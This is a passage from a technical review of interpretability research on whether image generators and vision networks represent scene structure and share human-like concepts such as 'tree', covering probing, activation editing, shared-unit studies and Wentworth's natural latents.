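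The probes may still be detecting something that correlates with depth rather than depth itself. Sky is far away, the ground at the bottom of a picture is near, and the main object is usually in focus. A direction for "sharp detail" could therefore score well as a detector of salient objects. The random-weights control does not rule this out. Testing the probes on pictures with a blurred figure in front of a sharp background would show whether they rely on sharpness.

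### Moving an object by changing activations

A probe can accurately predict depth from a model's activations even if later layers don't use that information. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues changed the activations until the probe predicted a different depth, then had the model finish generating the image.

They shifted the outline of each salient object by 90 to 120 pixels, both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They then held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They adjusted only the self-attention layers in the upsampling half, during the first five steps, and used the same prompt and starting noise as before. Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 edits.

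The object in the new picture had a median Dice score of 0.69 with the requested outline. The object in the original picture scored 0.46, which is well above zero because the shifted outline still overlaps the old one. In a similar experiment, the researchers shifted the whole depth map, and the edit reduced the median error relative to the requested map from 1.02 to 0.63.

Moving an object by editing activations is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the object can reappear elsewhere only if later computation depends on those activations. The result also counts against a purely local account, because the researchers specified only an outline, without fur, wheels or windows, and the model drew the object in the new place and background in the old one.

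The match was far from perfect, and the scores cover only position and depth, so they don't test whether shadows and reflections moved with the object. Similar edits at later steps could not move objects effectively, which fits evidence from other experiments that layout forms early.

In a few hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues also copied an object's depth to a second position and made the copy more distant. A second object appeared there, and in two scenes the more distant object was blurrier, although the depth map did not specify any blur. One distant object became smaller, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had already shrunk its outline in the depth map.

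### Surface normals, depth and albedo

Each visible point in a scene also has a surface normal (the direction the surface faces), an albedo (the surface's own colour, without the effect of lighting) and shading (the effect of the light). In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) got a bedroom-generating StyleGAN to produce maps of these properties without changing its weights.

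For each property *c*, they searched for one offset *d<sub>c</sub>* to the generator's codes:

$$d_c = \arg\min_d\; \mathbb{E}_w\,\lVert G(w + d) - P_c(G(w)) \rVert_1$$

*G*(*w*) is the ordinary picture, and *P<sub>c</sub>* is an existing network that estimates the property from that picture. The search used about 2,000 scenes, though 200 were often enough. For example, the same offset then turned any generated bedroom into its depth map.

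Two results are hard to explain by surface appearance alone. The researchers found the offsets for albedo and shading separately, yet multiplying the two maps approximately reproduced the picture, as multiplying true albedo and shading would. The maps of surface normals also changed little when the lighting in the bedroom changed, while maps from dedicated networks shifted by 8 degrees on average. Lighting doesn't affect a wall's orientation, so a representation of that orientation should stay stable when the lighting changes.

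The accuracy figures are less informative. Measured against the output of a network called ZoeDepth, the generator had a depth error of 0.102, compared with 0.124 for the best of the other depth networks. But the search had fitted the offset to ZoeDepth's output, which gave the generator an advantage. For surface normals, the generator's error was 0.083, compared with about 0.050 for the other networks.

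As a control, Bhattad and colleagues tried and failed to find an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture. This shows that an offset cannot produce every transformation, but the control is weak. A style in StyleGAN scales a unit's whole map, so it cannot directly move content across the picture, whatever the units represent. A stronger control would use a local pattern with no role in a scene, such as the output of an untrained network.

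The follow-up *Generative Models* (2023) recovers the same four properties from StyleGAN, Stable Diffusion and VQGAN, an autoregressive generator. Its method trains small additions to the existing weights. As few as 250 labelled images were enough, and in Stable Diffusion the additions could be as small as 0.04% of the model's weights. A network is unlikely to learn depth estimation from scratch with so little training, so much of the information was probably already there. Like a probe, though, this method shows that a property is easy to extract but not whether the generator uses it to produce ordinary images.

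### Recognising objects by shape

The networks that label generated pictures may rely on texture, which complicates the evidence about the tree units. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested whether generators have the same weakness. They turned a diffusion model into a classifier by adding noise to a test picture and removing it with a prompt for each possible answer, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the prompt whose result is closest to the test picture:

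$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here *x* is the test picture, *x<sub>t</sub>* its noisy version, *x̂<sub>θ</sub>* the model's reconstruction and *w<sub>t</sub>* a weight for each level of noise.

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which an object's shape suggests one answer and its texture suggests another. On these pictures, Google's diffusion model Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93%, both close to the human average.

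Part of this preference may come from the noise. Noise hides fine texture before it hides large outlines, so a classifier given noisy pictures has less texture to use. When Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to the pictures used to train and test a ResNet-50, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. With noise only in training, it rose to 57%.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Parti, which generates pictures token by token without denoising, had a shape bias of 92%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies networks trained both to classify pictures and to model them. Shape bias rose steadily as the generative objective was given more weight, approaching 0.7 in the best hybrids.

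A classifier can recognise a silhouette without representing depth or the direction of the light, so recognising shape doesn't show that a model represents a scene. The generators also did much worse than people on rotated pictures, and had trouble drawing upside-down objects on request. These scores don't describe individual features either, because a model that classifies mainly by shape can still have units that respond to leafy texture.

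### Errors in perspective and shadow

In a photograph, parallel edges of a building converge on a common vanishing point, and shadows are consistent with a single position of the sun. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, found that generated pictures differ systematically from photographs in both respects.

Four generators, including SDXL, made pictures from captions of real photographs, so that the two sets would have similar content. A network trained on pixels to tell real pictures from generated ones first identified the hard cases, which it misclassified or could not classify confidently. Three other classifiers then sorted the pictures without access to the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and shadows, another only line segments, and the third only a perspective field, an estimate of how each pixel is oriented relative to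 the horizon and vanishing points.

The three classifiers had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.97. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random photograph, so guessing gives 0.5. On indoor pictures where the pixel network scored 0.51, a classifier given only line segments scored 0.82. Classifiers trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky, also worked on four of the five other generators tested. The exception was DeepFloyd, whose pictures a classifier could detect only after training on them.

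Sarkar and colleagues point out that correct perspective and shadows need precise coordination between distant parts of an image, and they doubt that more data alone would fix the errors. Such errors are compatible with the depth features in Stable Diffusion, because several of the layers that Chen and colleagues probed work on a 16 by 16 grid, where each position covers 32 by 32 pixels. A map that coarse can represent a chair in front of a wall, but it is not precise enough to line up every window edge with one vanishing point.

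A high AUC also doesn't mean that most generated pictures contain a geometric mistake. If a generator drew flawless perspective but nearly always from the same kind of viewpoint, a classifier could learn to detect the viewpoint. Some published examples do show real mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources, but the scores don't separate mistakes from biases, such as a repeated viewpoint.

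### What generators get right and wrong in 2026

Rückerl (2026), in *The Camera Inside the Editor*, measured errors and preferences separately. He asked image editors to cover the floor of a room with a checkerboard, then calculated the camera implied by the painted tiles. The two sets of tile edges have vanishing points *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>. With *p* as the centre of the picture, the focal length *f* follows from

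$$f^2 = -(v_1 - p)\cdot(v_2 - p)$$

Suppose the picture is 1,024 pixels wide, and the vanishing points lie 800 pixels left and 900 pixels right of the centre, both 100 pixels above it. Then *f*<sup>2</sup> = 720,000 − 10,000, so *f* is about 843 pixels, roughly a 30 mm lens on a full-frame camera. The horizon runs through both points, 100 pixels above the centre, so the camera tilts down by about 7 degrees.

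The open model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 painted lines on 120 rendered views with known cameras, and the lines met their vanishing points to within 0.26 degrees. The camera tilt implied by the lines was off by 0.8 degrees and the focal length by 6%. Removing the floor's texture made no measurable difference in the two rooms that allowed a clean test, so the model must have taken the perspective from the rest of the room. This dependence on distant walls is easier to explain if the model represents the room's geometry.

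The editor was also biased towards a level camera with a lens of about 30 mm. It painted a view through an 85 mm lens as if the lens were about 58 mm, and reduced a sideways roll of 12 degrees to about 8.5. The bias was much stronger in FLUX.1 Kontext. When Rückerl asked either editor to draw the horizon, it put a line near the middle of the picture, wherever the horizon was. The geometry evidently affected what the models painted, even though they could not draw it on request.

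Lighting has improved too. Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) tested six editors in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* They took about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, each showing the same scene with a lamp on and off, and asked the editors to reproduce the change. They divided each edited picture by its input to isolate the change in light, then compared that change with the one in the real photographs. The measure ignored differences in exposure and in the lamp's colour. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the six, had an error of 0.81 when turning the lamp on, compared with 2.34 for GPT Image 1.5. These errors are multiples of the typical variation within a picture and leave out each model's worst 20% of results.

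The best editors matched real light closely, including many shadows and reflections. This extends the evidence from the lamps in the bedroom GAN to current systems. All six editors made larger errors where the lamp's light was weaker, usually farther from the lamp. Flux 2 Max once turned a lamp off but left the shadows the staircase had cast in its light.

*ControlVP* (2025) reports that text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion still draw buildings whose parallel lines do not converge correctly. *Refracting Reality* (2025) reports that the standard FLUX-dev model draws transparent objects without showing what is behind them, or shows something through them that is inconsistent with the rest of the scene.

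*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on prompts chosen for their difficulty, such as a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro, the best text-to-image model overall, met every requirement in only 13.1% of the physical tasks and 11.2% of the spatial ones, though these figures are weak evidence about ordinary pictures. When a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail, GPT-Image-2.5's success rate rose from 8.1% to 25.0% on the physical tasks but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on the spatial ones. Some physical failures therefore come from not working out what the picture should contain, while the spatial failures seem to arise in drawing it.

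Lin and Wang (2026) provide the strongest recent support for the patch hypothesis in *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?*. They asked five generators to draw a scene as scattered jigsaw pieces, so that parts of one object no longer lay side by side. GPT Image 2.6 nearly always drew the right number of pieces. But when it was given a reference picture to cut into nine pieces, they scored only 0.45 for restoring that picture. A perfect cut scored 0.92, and a perfect cut of an unrelated picture scored 0.43.

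Even without scattering, when the generators had to draw square tiles upright and in their original places with gaps between them, their results scored closer to an unrelated picture than to a perfect cut. The same systems reproduced the reference much better when they drew it whole. This is what one would expect if coherence depends on each patch matching its neighbours. The evidence isn't decisive, because an artist who understands a scene might also struggle to draw it in fragments, and training pictures are rarely split up this way. Lin and Wang also note that they measured the output, not the internal representation.

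Current generators get much of the perspective and light right in ordinary rooms, but lose coherence when a task requires coordination that photographs rarely show. A model with an approximate representation of the scene, which relies on learned correlations for the details, would behave much like this. Neither a full representation of scene structure nor surface appearance alone explains the pattern well.

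### Scene structure without a part for each object

The experiment that moved objects in Stable Diffusion gives good evidence that the model uses scene structure, but it did not find a component for any particular object. The reason lies in the probe. For one position, the gradient of the object probe's loss with respect to the activations is

$$(q - y)\,(w_{\text{object}} - w_{\text{background}})$$

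where *q* is the predicted probability that the position belongs to the object, *y* is 1 or 0 according to the requested outline, and the two *w* vectors are the probe's weights for its two labels. Only the first factor varies between positions and pictures. Apart from rescaling by the optimiser, the edit to a given layer at a given step always uses the same direction, whether the object is a person, a chair or a car. That direction may be a component for "in the foreground". It can't be one for "chair".

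A generator could represent a tree as a region with a leafy surface that is nearer than the wall behind it. Changing the depth would move the tree back, and changing the surface to brick would produce a brick tree. The tree would hide the correct part of the wall even though no single feature represented "tree".

Finding a feature for texture or colour is not evidence that the rest of the network lacks scene structure. Mazur and colleagues found features for both surface appearance and scene structure in FLUX.1-schnell. One is for red regions, whatever the object, and another is for reflections in water and mirrors, which relate an object to its surroundings.

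In the church generator, then, the 20 tree units could represent leafy texture even if other units represent which things stand in front of the building. Ablating the tree units and applying a depth probe to a later layer could help test this. If the units represent only how foliage looks, the probe should still detect a tree-shaped region in front of the wall. If they also represent the tree as an object, the depth in that region should change to that of the wall.

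## Whether different networks and people divide images the same way

Ablating the tree units in one church generator and checking the depth of the scene would show what those units do in that network, but a second generator, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, might have no such units. A feature found in only one network may be an accident of its training. If many networks develop it independently, it more probably reflects a division in the pictures, and people may divide them the same way. But networks can share a feature for a texture as easily as one for an object, so a shared feature still has to pass the other tests for a semantic component.

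### Hobson's prediction about saplings and plastic trees

*Alignment By Default* argued that many networks learn "tree" because it is a natural summary of the world. In the comments, Donald Hobson proposed comparing the "tree" neurons of two networks trained on different data, ideally with different architectures. He predicted that for things that are only roughly trees, such as logs, saplings, petrified trees and sparkly plastic Christmas trees, the networks would often differ widely on how much of a tree each one is.

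John Wentworth had argued that a category can be precise even if its edges are not. He compared it to a bell-shaped cluster of points, which has an exact mean and spread although some points lie between clusters. For example, suppose that one measurement *x* separates shrubs, which average 0, from trees, which average *μ*. If the two are equally common and both have a standard deviation of 1, the probability that something is a tree is

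$$P(\text{tree} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu(x - \mu/2)}}$$

A network with *μ* = 4 would give a sapling at *x* = 2 a 50% chance of being a tree, while a network with *μ* = 4.4 would give it 29%. Both would give a typical tree at *x* = 4 more than 99.9%, so they would disagree about the sapling despite having nearly the same concept of a tree.

Hobson replied that some data have no unique division. An evenly filled L shape, for instance, splits into two rectangles in two ways. Green trees, bare trees and green awnings form such an L if one axis is "tree or not" and the other is "green or not". One network could group the green trees with the bare trees and leave the awnings separate, while another could group the green trees with the awnings and leave the bare trees separate, so the two would differ on every awning and every bare tree.

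To confirm the prediction, researchers would need to find tree features that agree on clear cases but rank the edge cases very differently. Rankings are better to compare than raw activations, which have a different scale in each network. Comparing two copies of one network, trained from different random starts, would show how much disagreement arises by chance. People should rank the edge cases too, because if they disagree with each other as much as the networks do, the networks' disagreement is not evidence that the networks lack the human concept.

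The main studies of shared features compared networks on broad collections of pictures rather than on edge cases, so they provide only indirect evidence about the prediction.

### Units shared by generators and recognition networks

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matching units in three GANs and five recognition networks. They had a GAN draw 1,600 pictures, gave these to a recognition network, and compared every unit in the first network with every unit in the second. After enlarging the coarser of the two maps, they calculated the correlation between units *u* and *v* over all *N* combinations of picture and position:

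$$\text{corr}(u, v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,x} \frac{u_{i,x} - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \cdot \frac{v_{i,x} - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here *i* is the picture, *x* the position, and *μ* and *σ* are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The researchers kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. To find units common to several networks, they kept the GAN units that had a match in every recognition network, then merged those with similar maps. About 50 concepts typically remained for each set of pictures.

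The method uses no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to name. In pictures of people holding a fish called a tench, the concepts shared across networks included objects, such as the head, hand, shirt and fish, and features of surface appearance, such as contours, shading and skin tone.

One shared unit could have represented either hats or the colour red. To find out which, the researchers searched from several starting points for random inputs that made the GAN reproduce the unit's activation map. The resulting pictures showed that the unit represented red. The same search could be run on a unit that might represent either trees or the colour green, but a GAN that mostly generates green trees might produce them in both cases.

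The researchers also used the shared units for editing. They lowered one or two activation maps, then spent 500 steps adjusting the GAN's random input until its activations matched the edited maps. This emptied a glass of beer, cleared food from a plate and removed trees from a landscape. They adjusted the input because overwriting the units directly, as in the church experiment, left visible flaws in images from large GANs trained on varied pictures. This method gives cleaner images, but it is weaker evidence of what a unit does because a new input changes every layer.

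Networks can also make the same mistakes. In a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" units of both a GAN and a recognition network were active where the tongue would have been. Both had apparently learned the surroundings in which tongues appear. Most of the networks had trained on ImageNet, and networks that learn from the same photographs can pick up the same coincidence. Hobson's test avoids some of this risk by requiring different training data.

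The method cannot compare two GANs directly, because it is hard to make both generate the same image. It also failed on diffusion models. The researchers guessed that this was because the noisy image entering each step determines the result more than any one unit does.

### How sharing changes with size

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to diffusion transformers that generate an image in a single step, in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They used 50,000 images and counted two units as a match only if each was the other's best match. When they shuffled the positions in one network's activations, so that they no longer lined up with the other's, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

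Larger networks shared more units, but a smaller proportion of their total. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared proportion falls by about 60%.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for units. Rank a network's features by importance, *r* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that importance falls as *r*<sup>−β</sup>, with *β* above 1. Let *s<sub>r</sub>* measure how cleanly a single unit isolates feature *r*. The explanation assumes that training arrives at the values that solve

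$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where *N* is the number of units and *κ* is a constant. Because of the logarithm, purifying an already clean feature brings little benefit. The solution is *s<sub>r</sub>* = (*r*<sub>0</sub>/*r*)<sup>β</sup> − 1 up to a cutoff rank *r*<sub>0</sub>, and zero beyond it. The limit on the total makes *r*<sub>0</sub> grow as *N*<sup>1/β</sup>, so powers between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to a *β* between about 1.4 and 2.

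On this account, important features get their own units, which match across networks, while less important features share units in mixtures that differ between networks. If that is right, large networks should have matching units for ordinary trees, which are common in photographs, but may well represent petrified trees differently. Hobson's prediction and Wentworth's argument could then both be largely correct.

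The shared units also seemed to have clearer meanings in larger networks, including the diffusion models, while the other units became less clear. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged clarity from the 20 pictures that most activated each unit. Separately, it predicted with 79% accuracy which of ten further pictures would activate a unit, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers instructed it to count "striped patterns" and "glossy surfaces" as single meanings, so a clear unit could still be a texture unit. They tested removing shared units only in a language model, so the study does not establish that shared units control what an image generator draws.

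One recognition network, DINOv3, did not follow the trend. Its training adds constraints on the activations in its middle layers, which may change how features line up with units.

### What people see in the shared dimensions

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge what networks have in common. They gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models, none of which were image generators. For each model, they measured how similar its late-layer activations were for every pair of photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension. Animals might score high on one dimension, and yellow things on another.

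Each dimension then received a score for how consistently it recurs in the other 161 models, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54, about two thirds of the practical maximum of 0.84, which is how closely repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed.

Online workers looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. In 80% of the most shared dimensions, the photographs had an object or concept in common, sometimes along with a similar appearance. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting which objects people consider similar.

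This is good evidence that networks and people divide photographs of objects in partly the same way, and that they share more than colour and texture. It is weaker evidence about trees in a network that generates images of churches, because the study covered recognition networks. Top-scoring photographs can also mislead. The less shared dimensions accounted for about as much of each model's similarities as the shared ones did, so much of what a network represents may be specific to that network.

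Differences in architecture, training method, training data and size did not explain which dimensions were shared. This is some evidence against Hobson's view that such details determine where a network's boundaries fall, although he was thinking of edge cases and these photographs mostly showed clear examples.

### Sparse features across networks and training runs

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on different networks produce dictionaries that are hard to compare. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one dictionary of 6,144 entries for three recognition networks. During training, the entries active for one network had to reconstruct the activations of all three.

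More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in each network. When one of roughly the 100 most important entries was active in one network, it was also active at the same place in the other two 50–80% of the time. The shared entries ranged from "yellow" and "blue" to dog faces and bolts. However, joint training favors shared features, so it may produce some that would not appear in any network on its own. Only 23–38% of the entries closely matched an entry in a dictionary trained on one network alone.

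An entry for brown grass comes closest to the kind of disagreement that Hobson expected. It marked grass in ordinary photographs, but when the researchers constructed pictures to excite it as strongly as possible, some networks' pictures included birds. The feature apparently covered the same typical examples across the networks, but what else it covered varied.

A few entries were active in only one network. The entries for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes were active only in DINOv2. Features for scene structure may therefore be less widely shared than features for common objects, at least among recognition networks.

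Dictionaries trained on the same network can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one layer of a language model, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the entries recurred. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that in large vision models, small changes to the training data can also change the dictionary significantly. It proposes restricting every direction in the dictionary to a weighted average of activations that the network produced.

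In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable entries carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations. The unstable entries matter little individually, but they are not simply noise, because they reflect recurring subspaces, as in the experiments Shi and colleagues describe. If two generators' dictionaries disagree about "tree", researchers should therefore first check how much two dictionaries for the same generator disagree.

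### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a theory of when different observers should find the same variables. Its central idea is the natural latent, a variable that an observer can infer from any one of many parts of a system and that accounts for everything those parts have in common.

Take two patches of foliage from one tree in a picture. Each patch reveals the species, the season and the light. Once these are known, the exact arrangement of leaves in one patch says nothing more about the arrangement in the other. In symbols, a variable Λ is a natural latent of patches *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> if

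$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The first condition, redundancy, is that either patch alone is enough to work out Λ. The second, mediation, is that the patches are independent given Λ. Real pictures satisfy both only approximately, and Wentworth considers the ability to handle approximation the main advance over his earlier theory.

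If two networks find variables that satisfy both conditions, those variables carry the same information. Call the variables Λ and Γ. Given Λ, the two patches are independent, yet Γ can still be determined from either one. This can happen only if Γ has a single value once Λ is known, so Λ determines Γ. By the same argument, Γ determines Λ.

Networks that hold the same information about trees may still divide it differently. One could store species and season separately, while another stores greenness and some mixture of the rest. Natural latents therefore give a reason to expect networks to share information about trees, but they do not by themselves show whether a particular unit represents "tree" or "green".

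### An image editor built on the theory

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and turn them into the controls of an image editor. If the theory of natural latents was right, these controls should match human concepts better than earlier ones, so edits would feel like direct changes to the things in the picture. They wanted, for example, to be able to move one person's head.

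In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth writes that he and Lorell took the easiest and crudest option at every turn, hoping it would either work or teach them something by failing. After three to four months it did not work very well, and they had learned little. They now consider the project "a pretty major mistake". Wentworth's earlier trial on a small network for handwritten digits had gone about equally well, but the goal there was only to move anything at all in a natural way.

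The failure is only slight evidence against the theory, because the project took shortcuts at every step and would probably have failed even if the theory were true. Suppose, for illustration, that the project had a 10% chance of success if the theory was right and a 2% chance if it was wrong. Failure would then lower a 50% belief in the theory to about 48%. The failure is stronger evidence against the method, though nobody knows which shortcut caused it.

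Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg had already moved whole objects in Stable Diffusion using labelled outlines. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find the variables without labels and to move a single part of a person. The right variables may therefore exist but be hard to find.

One commenter suggested testing the theory on much larger image models, since larger models sometimes have less muddled representations. Others expected larger models to be harder to interpret. Dravid and colleagues later found that the shared units became clearer with size while the rest became less clear, which partly supports both views.

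### The 2025 update and its critics

By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had shifted their main focus from natural latents to looking for the next piece of the theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth still calls natural latents a major foothold and says one could reasonably consider them the only rigorous one so far. By his account, they reveal much about which information a system must pass around but less about how to represent it, and they do not explain how to fill in fine detail from a summary.

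He describes two ways forward. The first starts with physical systems such as a gas, where collisions soon make everything unpredictable except a few quantities like the total energy. The second is to train several neural network architectures on several sets of real-world data, ideally images or video, and look for what they all learn to represent. The second approach would also test Hobson's prediction if it included edge cases.

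Some of the replies doubted that a single theory of concepts is close, or even possible. One critic compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Another thought that some concepts, such as love and humour, depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, so a different kind of mind might not find them natural. This objection is weaker for concepts such as trees. A third commenter pointed out that training improves a network by small local steps, so what it learns can depend on the path it takes. That could be one reason networks divide the same pictures differently.

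The criticism most relevant to image generators is that natural latents don't distinguish individual objects from categories. Patches of one tree are enough to infer facts about that tree, such as its species and where it stands, but learning what trees have in common requires comparing many of them. Moving one person's head requires a variable for an individual, while Hobson's prediction is about categories. A generator could therefore have a good control for the position of a particular plastic Christmas tree without having any feature that determines whether it counts as a tree.
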